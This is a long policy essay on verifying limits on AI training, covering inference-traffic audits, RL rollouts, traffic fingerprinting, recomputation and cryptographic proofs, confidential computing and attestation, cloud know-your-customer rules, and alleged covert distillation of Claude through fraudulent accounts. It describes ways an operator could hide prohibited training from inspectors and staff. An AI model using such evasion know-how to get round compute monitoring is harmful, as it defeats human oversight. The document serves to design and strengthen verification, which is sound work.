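When traffic fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of its servers to research and training. Training on machines that serve users by day can therefore be ordinary, and an agreement would have to specify how much of it is allowed. At the speed assumed for the example, 18,400 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 38 hours and reach 10^26 in a little over five months. The operator should declare this work, and the inspector should compare traffic with the number of machines serving users hour by hour instead of using a daily average. Servers lent to research at night should be serving users again by the morning peak.

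### Checking the tokens against other records

The operator also records the token counts, so the inspector has to check them. If 20,000 chips were serving users at DeepSeek's average speeds, they would handle about 11 times DeepSeek's daily traffic, including nearly two trillion output tokens a day. That much use should leave evidence outside the operator's records.

People send fewer requests at night, and offices send fewer at weekends. Traffic that hardly changes is odd for a chatbot with users in one country, but it may be normal for a worldwide service or for AI agents that work through the night. Lower prices at night, which DeepSeek has offered, can also flatten the pattern by giving customers a reason to delay their requests.

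The inspector can also check how much data leaves the building, since invented answers would add nothing to it, but the number of bytes per token depends on the format. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that services often send each token as soon as it is ready, with about 200 bytes of packaging. DeepSeek's output for the day would come to about 34 TB if sent that way, but less than 1 TB as plain text, at around four bytes per token. The inspector needs to know the format before concluding that the traffic is too small.

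Revenue gives a rough cross-check. At R1's prices, DeepSeek's tokens for the day would have been worth $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). That is about $13 per chip-hour. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would bring in roughly $900 million over the 145 days of the secret run, and the company's finance staff would know whether it had received that money.

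Actual revenue can be much lower than the theoretical figure for legitimate reasons. DeepSeek earned less because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers used the night discount. An operator could likewise attribute missing income to free users. The inspector can then look at app downloads, surveys and independent estimates of web traffic. These are imprecise, but they should distinguish a service with 100 million users from one with a million. They are much less useful for a service that mainly sells to companies that build it into their own software.

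The inspector can draw tokens at random from the logs and ask the business customers behind them to confirm their monthly totals. This will select large customers most often, which is useful because they account for most of the machines. Customers don't have to reveal what they asked the model. Their answers are weak evidence unless the customers are independent of the operator. When customers encrypt their workloads, the operator itself can show less.

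### When real inference feeds training

A cluster can be helping to train a prohibited model even when all of these figures agree, because training now includes a great deal of inference. In a typical reinforcement-learning system, as SemiAnalysis describes it, a generator runs the model on a set of prompts to produce rollouts, an environment scores them (by testing code the model has written, for example), and a trainer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The generator produces real tokens and needs the machines it uses, and its power draw and network traffic should look much like those of an inference service for customers.

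Developers don't seem to publish the share of training compute that goes to rollouts, but the DeepSeek figures allow a rough estimate. At 14,800 output tokens per second per server, each chip generates about 1,850. Learning from a token takes about six FLOP for each active parameter, and DeepSeek's model uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. With the example's 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one chip can learn from:

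4 × 10^14 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 1,800 tokens per second

The two speeds are almost equal. If the developer trained once on every rollout, about half of the chips would be generating. If it kept only the most useful quarter of the rollouts, generation would take about 80% of them. The estimate leaves out the time needed to read prompts and score results, and a different model could change it considerably.

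The 20,000 chips in the example could therefore be running only inference while about 5,000 chips elsewhere adjusted the weights. An inspector who checked only the declared cluster would find a busy and apparently legitimate service.

The most obvious sign would be who the customer is, because rollouts go back to the developer. The operator would have to record them as internal use, and an internal team should be able to explain why it needs trillions of tokens a day. But large internal use is now normal at AI companies. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure for a company under no limits, capabilities research uses 66% of the computing, more than three times the share that serves customers. The links to training in their proposed database would help here.

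The model's weights also change throughout reinforcement learning, whereas a public service usually keeps the same model for weeks. An inspector can therefore ask which version produced each answer and how often the operator loads a new one. These questions don't help if a fixed, permitted model writes text or solutions that the operator then uses to train a different model. The operator could describe the inference truthfully, and the violation would depend entirely on how the answers were used afterwards.

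Ord (2025) makes a similar policy distinction in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, arguing that the effects of using more computing for inference depend on whether developers use it to serve outside users or in an internal training programme.

### Fingerprints, reruns and proofs

Three stronger checks make it much harder to falsify the traffic itself.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
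|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of all traffic | The records that the operator produces later are the ones that crossed the cluster's outside connections | What produced them, and any work whose results stayed inside |
| Recomputation of a random sample | The declared model gives the recorded answers to the recorded requests | Who wanted the answers, where they went and what else the chips did |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | A particular set of weights produced the answer, although the inspector never sees the weights | Who wanted the answer, where it went, and whether the declared chips produced it |

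In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world hashes the data that passes through it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility, where a mismatched hash would reveal any altered record.

The device also rewrites the timing of messages and some of their technical fields, so that the operator can't use these to hide information. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which matters because proving that a chip has no hidden function is very difficult.

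Random sampling makes the method practical. With 3,200 samples, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. But the operator has to keep all the data. If the 80,000 chips used honestly in the example handled as much traffic per chip as DeepSeek's, their output alone would be about 1.5 million GB a day in the bulky format.

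Cankaya and colleagues point out that their device stops the results of hidden work from leaving through the cables but does not directly prevent the work itself. It also relies on physical monitoring of the site, since somebody could carry out a disk or install another connection. A secretly trained model would be of little use while it remained in the building, but the operator might be willing to wait.

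When the inspector has a sampled request rerun on the declared model, small rounding differences can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. The operator therefore has to use software that gives repeatable results or record enough detail to reproduce the original calculation. Repeatable software now seems to run only around 5% slower.

Fingerprints and recomputation work well together. An operator can invent a log with almost no computing, but if an answer crossed the cable at the recorded time and a rerun reproduces it, it must have come from running the model. Faking the service would therefore take most of the computing that the operator claims to use for it.

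Rerunning the work, however, requires loading the operator's model and its users' messages onto machines that the inspector trusts. Cryptographic proofs avoid this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each answer, the operator can then prove that those weights generated the answer, without revealing anything else about them. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), Anthropic's intended uses include letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference and that a company serves only approved models.

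FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. As recently as March, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, described existing systems as prohibitively slow, with hundreds of seconds of work per query, and looked for a lighter kind of proof. Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU compute as the inference itself, so an operator would need about six million more chips to prove every answer from 80,000 chips.

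An inspector needs only a sample of the answers. If each of the 3,200 samples had 1,024 tokens, a single H100 could generate proofs for all of them in a little over eight hours. The inspector would need about 15 hours to check the proofs on an ordinary processor, at 17 seconds each. The operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose, and the fingerprints ensure this.

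Request length is a bigger obstacle than cost. Razzaq notes that FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a coding agent may read many times that before it writes anything. If the inspector left long requests out of the sample, the operator could hide false requests among them. The software is also new. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that a false claim should not pass, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code match.

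### Whether to rely on inference checks alone

Some researchers would begin an agreement by stopping all training on monitored machines and checking only that the machines run permitted models. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, the AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040* recommends starting this way and adding verified training later. Inspectors would then have a narrower question to answer. A permitted model is a fixed file, requests and answers are small, and anybody with the file can repeat the work. Training is harder to check because the model keeps changing, the inputs are enormous, and developers want to keep their methods secret.

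Inference checks could also make an agreement less expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed shut. Working tools would let the data centres reopen for inference.

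Lui doesn't dispute that inference checks are useful, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, and governments that refuse a complete halt might accept it.

Rollouts are the main technical objection. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. It names three measures, any one of which would probably make training with today's methods impractical:

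- The inspector accounts for more than 95% of the machines' computing or memory with declared inference.
- The inspector has the machines' memory wiped every few minutes, and the operator reloads only approved models.
- Recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the output traffic unexplained.

In a stricter version of the traffic test, the inspector accounts for the computing by rerunning a sample of requests, measuring how much computing they use and comparing the total with what the machines can do. An error of 5% would be much smaller than the gap of more than a third between the speeds of DeepSeek's servers and LMSYS's. Among the other measures, Amodo's first attempt at a verifiable memory wipe reportedly took about a day for one rack, and existing recomputation prototypes leave about 1% of the traffic unexplained. The essay's author guessed that these measures would gain at least a year,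 and later became more optimistic about developing them at short notice.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing inspectors would miss. The essay assumes that a country might hide 5% of its chips, since intelligence agencies have often been wrong by more than that about tanks and warheads. The AI Futures Project hopes that unmonitored chips could be as little as 0.1% of the world's total. If the hidden share is that small, few hidden machines would be available to train on the rollouts, though low-communication training might let the monitored machines do some of the training. Lifland argues that this is why nearly every limit on AI research, even one that doesn't mention computing, needs an audited account of all computing.

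How well inference checks work also depends on who runs the cluster. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor or control inference. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself. For the near future, inference checks are therefore better suited to a company whose government wants them to work.

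Inference checks are also better suited to a ban than to a conditional limit. An operator with a permit for one training run can lawfully generate rollouts and use a permitted set of machines to train on them. Even perfect inference checks would not show whether the rollouts went to the permitted run or to a larger one, so the inspector would have to verify the training too.

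## What encrypted computing hides from the cluster's operator

Many of the checks described so far assume that an operator can show an inspector what its machines did. A cloud provider may be unable to, because customers with sensitive data or valuable models can now use confidential computing, which means renting chips that hide their work from the provider while it runs. An honest provider could therefore host a prohibited training run without knowing it, and a dishonest one could plausibly claim not to have known. Inspectors could, however, use attestation, a feature of the same technology that lets a chip prove what software is running.

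### How a chip can do work that its owner can't read

Encryption has long protected files in storage and messages in transit. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and at that point a cloud provider's own software can read the memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with features built into the processors. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works on NVIDIA's chips. In outline:

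1. The provider starts a virtual machine, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The server's main processor, the CPU, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.
2. The provider assigns one or more GPUs to the virtual machine. Each starts in confidential mode and accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.
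3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key. Data then passes between them through shared memory that the provider can read but not decipher.
4. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings. The signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. The CPU signs a similar report on the software that the virtual machine started with.
5. The customer, or a service acting for it, checks both reports.
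6. If they are in order, the customer releases the keys that decrypt its model and data, and the work begins.

*EnclaveX* (2026) explains how to check the GPU's report. A chain of certificates linking the chip's keys to NVIDIA shows that the chip is genuine. The report also identifies the GPU's driver and firmware, which the customer compares with reference files from NVIDIA.

### From one chip to a rack

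For a large training run, it matters how many chips can share this protection.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One GPU, or a whole server of eight | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | Protected across the rack, according to NVIDIA |

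Encrypted computing expanded gradually to larger groups of GPUs. NVIDIA's August release notes listed the B200 only for single-GPU use (NVIDIA, 2025), but by 2026 researchers were testing all eight GPUs together. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" at that scale.

Three sets of measurements show how confidential computing affects performance, all from companies with an interest in selling it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared confidential and ordinary runs on a server with eight B200s. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, made similar comparisons on a B300. NVIDIA reports its own test in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

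| Work | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | Output about 1–3% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, tuned software | Output 1–7.5% lower | NVIDIA |
| Inference, default settings | Output 13–27% lower | Yin and Wang |
| Inference, standard software without the fixes | Output 30–40% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | Each step 11–13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
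| Training, 8-bit numbers | Each step 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Yin and Wang measured the arithmetic itself at 99.8% of its normal speed. The losses come from moving data between the CPU and the GPU and from encrypting the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that studies of the H100 also found the CPU–GPU transfer to be an important cause. Much of the loss in inference is avoidable. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of it.

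At the 16-bit rate, the 145-day run in the example would take about 161–164 days. But Asad and Grunseid trained their models inside one server, and 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 such servers. Confidential mode stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with the network, so the data has to pass through the CPU, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of training across servers in this mode, but a rough estimate is possible. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 TB of memory during training, and its gradients come to 2 TB in 16-bit numbers. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory:

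16 TB ÷ 183 GB ≈ 88 chips for each copy of the model

2 TB ÷ 88 ≈ 23 GB of gradients on each chip

Combining the gradients takes two passes, so in every step each chip sends and receives about 45 GB, which takes 4.5 seconds in each direction. If a step normally takes ten seconds and none of this traffic overlaps with the calculations, the run would take 45–90% longer, depending on how much the sending and receiving overlap. Good software would reduce the delay by transferring some of the data during the calculations, but the estimate also leaves out the traffic within each copy of the model, which would span 11 servers.

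Existing software might do much worse. When Yin and Wang switched off the fast links between GPUs, the standard communication software fell back to a route that carried only about 10 MB per second. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of verification researchers, says confidential computing is typically not yet practical for large-scale training, or for inference with models of several terabytes.

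A customer who supposedly trains on thousands of chips in confidential mode is therefore unusual in 2026, and an inspector should look at that customer early. Confidential inference on single servers, by contrast, is an ordinary product. This difference may not last, since racks like Vera Rubin's put more chips inside one protected group. Asad and Grunseid also expect a newer hardware standard to let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, so that data would no longer have to pass through the CPU.

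### What the provider's staff can still see

| What staff might want to know | In a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|
| Model weights, training data, users' messages | Hidden |
| The customer's code | Hidden while it runs, though staff may know the standard software that started the machine |
| Detailed readings from the GPU | Performance counters are off, and remote management tools show only the card's health |
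| Who the customer is and who pays | Visible, if the customer's documents are honest |
| Which chips the customer has, and for how long | Visible, because the provider assigns them |
| Power draw | Visible |
| Traffic between servers and to the outside | Amount and timing visible |
| Files in the provider's storage | Size and timing visible |

Confidential mode has little effect on power draw. At the busiest load in one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, the GPU drew 712 watts in confidential mode and 728 watts otherwise. A provider could still use an external power meter to look for training. However, the classifiers described earlier would need new tests, because encryption makes chips spend longer communicating in each step. Methods that rely on the chip's own telemetry would lose much of their input.

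An honest cloud company might host the example's secret run under these conditions. It would know that one customer had held 20,000 chips for 145 days, and that the servers exchanged large amounts of data every few seconds and saved enormous files at intervals. It would not know which model the customer was training, on what data, or whether the customer had a permit. The company could still calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the company could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

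Confidential computing helps a dishonest operator hide covert training from its own staff. Reliability engineers normally have to read a job's logs and code. If the job is confidential, they can't, and they have a respectable explanation in the customer having paid for privacy. A storage administrator who notices very large files at regular intervals can give the same reason for never opening them.

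However, somebody still has to diagnose failures, and the customer's engineers must do it if the provider's can't. If the customer is really a front for the operator, those engineers have to know what the job is. The arrangement moves the people who know to another payroll without reducing their number. An inspector should ask who holds the encryption keys and who is called when the job stops at night, then interview those people. It would be very suspicious if a customer with 20,000 chips had no engineers.

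The inspector can also check whether the workload was really hidden from the operator, because the customer can pass on the chips' attestation reports, which show whether confidential mode was on. If it was off, the operator's staff could have looked at the workload. If the operator and the customer are secretly the same organisation, the encryption hides nothing from the people in charge, because they hold the keys.

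### Attestation as evidence for an inspector

In an ordinary cloud, customers use attestation to check the provider's machine. An inspector could use the same reports to check an operator's declaration. If the operator declares that a block of chips runs only a particular inference program, each server could sign a statement of what it started, and the inspector would compare that statement with the program's hash. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a similar use of hashes for military systems, in which inspectors would examine the software once, keep its hash and later check that nobody had changed the software.

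Attestation could also protect the operator's secrets, since an inspector can recognise an approved program without seeing the model or the users' messages. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* adds that confidential virtual machines run ordinary software, whereas earlier TEEs needed purpose-built programs. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security features could eventually have smaller margins of error than any other kind of check.

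The two sides would first need a list of approved software, which would be hard to draw up. NVIDIA's reference files show that a driver is genuine, but the same driver is used for both training and inference, as is a standard installation of Linux and PyTorch. Attesting a program helps the inspector only if the program can't be used for anything but its approved purpose. An approved inference program would have to load only listed models, leave their weights unchanged and prevent anyone from starting other software beside it. An independent expert would have to confirm this, and do so again after every update.

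Attestation usually happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA. A report from January doesn't show what a chip did in March, because somebody may have restarted it with different software since then. The inspector would need fresh reports at unpredictable times, or a continuous record from the approved program. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. But they say researchers have yet to find a reliable way to check the code and locate the models and data even when the operator tries to obscure them.

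The evidence must also cover every chip. If 80,000 chips in the example cluster report approved software, those reports don't show what the other 20,000 are running. The inspector has to match the chip identities in the reports to those found in a physical count. Some of the equipment around the chips needs checking too. According to NVIDIA, attestation on H100 and H200 servers covers the switches that connect the GPUs. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that a customer can't verify the software that sets up those connections or the routes that data takes.

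*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a valid report doesn't show where the chip is, either. In related research, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer can verify a legitimate server but end up sending data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven remedies the team tested prevented this. An inspector who collects reports over the internet might therefore receive them from chips in another building. Reading the chips' identities on site would be safer.

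Finally, everyone has to trust the chipmaker, because whoever controls the factory keys could certify a false report. A Chinese inspector would have less reason to accept NVIDIA's word about a cluster in the United States than an American inspector would about one in China. The problem is worse if a country accused of cheating designed the chips itself. Baker and colleagues propose scanning samples of finished chips to check that they match a published design. They also want well-vetted, open designs for the security features, and warn that states may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

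### When the suspect owns the building

Confidential computing mainly protects against an operator's software and against fairly simple tampering with the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large AI models, also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or swaps the GPUs.

Research has since shown that physical access is a more serious weakness than customers may have assumed. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke the protection on Intel and AMD processors and showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. The attack required physical access to the server but not a state's resources. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Another attack on both companies' technology followed in September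 2026, as *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes.

How far an inspector can trust attestation reports depends on whether the suspect is the customer or the operator. If the operator is honest and the customer is the suspect, the customer is probably hundreds of kilometres from the machines and can't use these attacks, so its reports are fairly good evidence. A suspect operator owns the servers, employs the guards and can prepare for months before the first inspection, so reports from its chips could be false even if every signature is valid.

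*AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that attestation is probably insufficient on its own when a hostile state controls the data centre. Sealed enclosures that record any attempt to open them would help, as would measurements taken outside the chips, such as power draw. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids the need for chips that both sides trust by collecting evidence with network taps.

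Attestation is still useful at a suspect's cluster, since defeating it would increase the number of staff who know about the covert training. But an inspector shouldn't relax the other checks just because the attestation reports look good.

### Knowing the customer

A provider that can't see what a customer is computing can still find out who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal compares this to the "know-your-customer" programmes familiar from banking (Justia, 2024). According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, providers would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer, and make sure that foreign resellers ran adequate checks.

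The proposal would also require providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* says reports would be due within 15 days and would cover the customer, the amount of computing, the expected dates and the security of the weights. It also notes that providers would need a clearer definition that they could apply before a run begins.

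The rule isn't in force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, the one on AI, in January 2025.

Existing export rules are narrower. Guidance from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, covers AI training that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of parties headquartered in China and certain other countries. A company may not proceed with a transaction if it knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and it may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence.

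| Check on the customer | What the provider has to do | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account checks | Collect what it needs to send a bill | The real owner behind a company | Business practice |
| Proposed US customer rule | Identify foreign customers and their owners; report large training runs | Domestic customers; runs it doesn't recognise as training | Proposed in 2024, not in force |
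| US export rules | Refuse business that it knows is a violation; not avoid finding out | Training for purposes the rules don't cover | In force |

Identity checks complement attestation, which can show what software ran but not who benefited. These checks are weak against a front company with genuine papers, so the beneficial owner matters more than the name on the account. They also depend on the provider's honesty. Neither American rule would bind a foreign government that runs its own cloud.

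The proposed rule's definition of knowledge may be the most useful part for an AI agreement to copy. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which a regulator can infer from wilful blindness. Encryption would then be a poor excuse for a provider that had rented out 20,000 chips for five months, because its staff could have asked the customer what the code was for even if they could not read it.

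## Signs left by gathering training data

A customer can encrypt its code, but it still has to get training data from somewhere. Websites, publishers and contractors usually don't notice somebody collecting ordinary text, even though a frontier model learns from trillions of words. Someone is more likely to notice when the customer needs material that people have to write, grade or sell, or when it copies answers from a competitor's model.

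### Sixty terabytes

Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the run in the example. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), which compares small language models, uses 0.24 tokens per byte as an approximation for prose, or about four bytes per token:

15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 TB

The training data fits on two or three of the largest hard disks, and copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 hours. During the 145-day run, the chips would read it at an average of less than 5 MB per second. The example's 80,000 honest chips could send out about 25 times as much data in a day, in the bulky format that many services use. Baker and colleagues were therefore right that stored data is too small to track. A storage administrator is much more likely to notice the checkpoints, since each is about 14 TB and a run saves many.

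### How much is already public

An operator may not need to collect web text, because the non-profit Common Crawl has been copying web pages for years and gives the copies away. Its collection has over 300 billion pages and grows by 3–5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). One public extract, DCLM-Pool, has 240 trillion tokens from pages gathered before 2023, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). That is 16 times what the example needs, though much of the text is low-quality or repetitive.

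Cleaned collections are also large enough. FineWeb has more than 18.5 trillion tokens of English, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), and RedPajama-v2 has about 30 trillion, according to *UltraX* (2026). Recent training sets are similar in size. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion.

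*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the best evidence that public data can support a large training run. Nvidia trained this model on 20 trillion tokens and released training data, the recipe and the reinforcement learning environments. The model uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so the main training run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the draft treaty's limit. A run just under that limit needs less text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that uses 13.2 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP. FineWeb alone is larger than that training set.

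Preparing the training data would take few people. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens from four public sources that their makers had already filtered. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that, with enough training, unfiltered text gave better results than text filtered by any of five methods. Its experiments used at most 10 billion tokens of text, so this may not hold for a frontier model.

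An inspector can't assume that a secret project would have to crawl the web, even though public collections have gaps. Common Crawl, for example, leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. The leading American companies don't publish the contents of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' advantage comes from private data.

### Who would notice each kind

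| Kind of data | Who has to take part | What they would see | An ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Website operators, if the developer runs its own crawler | Heavy automated traffic | Search, or an assistant that fetches pages for its users |
| Books and licensed material | Publishers, booksellers, scanning firms, lawyers | Bulk orders and contracts | A searchable library; a permitted model |
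| Code | Sites that host code | Bulk copying of projects | Code search; checks for security flaws |
| Images and video | Media sites; engineers who run the downloads | Very large transfers | A video service; satellite or medical research |
| Human ratings and expert work | Contractors and the firms that hire them | Questions, draft answers, grading instructions | Quality checks on an existing service |
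| Reinforcement-learning environments | Programmers and experts who build the tasks | Practice tasks with automatic scoring | Testing AI agents before using them |
| Outputs of other models | The company that runs the model; resellers | Many similar prompts from linked accounts | A business that uses AI heavily |

Code is much like web text. Nvidia collected 173 billion new tokens of code (less than a terabyte) from GitHub for Nemotron 3 Ultra and has released the result.

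Video is much larger than other training data. At an assumed 1 GB per hour, ten million hours would fill 10,000 TB, over 160 times as much as the text. Network staff would notice a download of that size, although a company with a video product could explain it, and a text-only model needs no video. In 2024 the news site 404 Media obtained internal messages about a large video-downloading project at Nvidia. Employees had asked about the legal risks, and managers had told them that the project had approval from above. The project became public through the leaked messages, not because a video site had traced the downloads.

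### Crawlers and books

Website operators mainly notice crawlers that cause trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one AI crawler had downloaded 73 TB of its files in a month, costing it over $5,000. A fault had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly, so this one host sent out more data than the whole 60 TB training set.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in 2025 that its bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated downloads. The extra load became a visible problem when a rush of readers after Jimmy Carter's death filled some of the site's connections.

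Both cases involve crawlers that strained servers, and nobody knows how many others caused no trouble. Website operators can record the address a crawler uses and the name it gives, but they can't see which cluster later uses the pages. Such traffic is also easy to explain if the cluster is said to run an inference service, since many AI assistants now look things up for their users. It would be much harder to explain why a weather centre was crawling novels and discussion forums.

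Gathering books requires more people. In June 2025, in a copyright case that authors had brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company wrote in an internal plan that it did not want the scanning project to be known. The Washington Post reported this in 2026, after the court unsealed the plan.

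Booksellers and scanning firms had handled all those books, but the public learned of the project from a lawsuit. Buying and scanning books is a normal business, so these firms presumably had little reason to report it, and an inspector would have to ask them.

Authors suing Meta alleged in early 2025 that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 TB from pirate libraries. This is more than the 60 TB for all of the example's text, probably because many book files contain page images. The evidence included messages in which employees worried about what they were doing. Again, this evidence became public because a court could make the company hand over internal records. An AI agreement would have to give inspectors a similar power, or they could miss book collections of this size.

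Books also make up a fairly small part of the total. If the average book has 130,000 tokens, seven million books would contain about 0.9 trillion tokens, or 6% of 15 trillion. An operator could leave them out and accept a somewhat worse model.

### Answers copied from other models

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models or has permission. But in 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing it covertly on a huge scale.

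Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* makes larger allegations.

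| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, the alleged Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A single busy AI agent might send that many, though a person wouldn't, so the number alone is weak evidence. Anthropic relied more on connections between accounts. In February it said that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and that request metadata led to specific researchers. It also said that metadata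 from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The MiniMax case is the most encouraging for an inspector. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the suspicious traffic switched to it within 24 hours. A company using Claude in its ordinary business might also switch to a better model, but probably not so quickly and for such repetitive tasks.

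These accusations come from a competitor. A joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supports them. It names six companies and says the activity began in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew. But the advisory may rest partly on information from the accusing companies, and at least one of its dates looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

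If the allegations are broadly true, a developer can keep collecting model outputs long after somebody has noticed. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic moved to another. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the company's own early estimate that newer defences have cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

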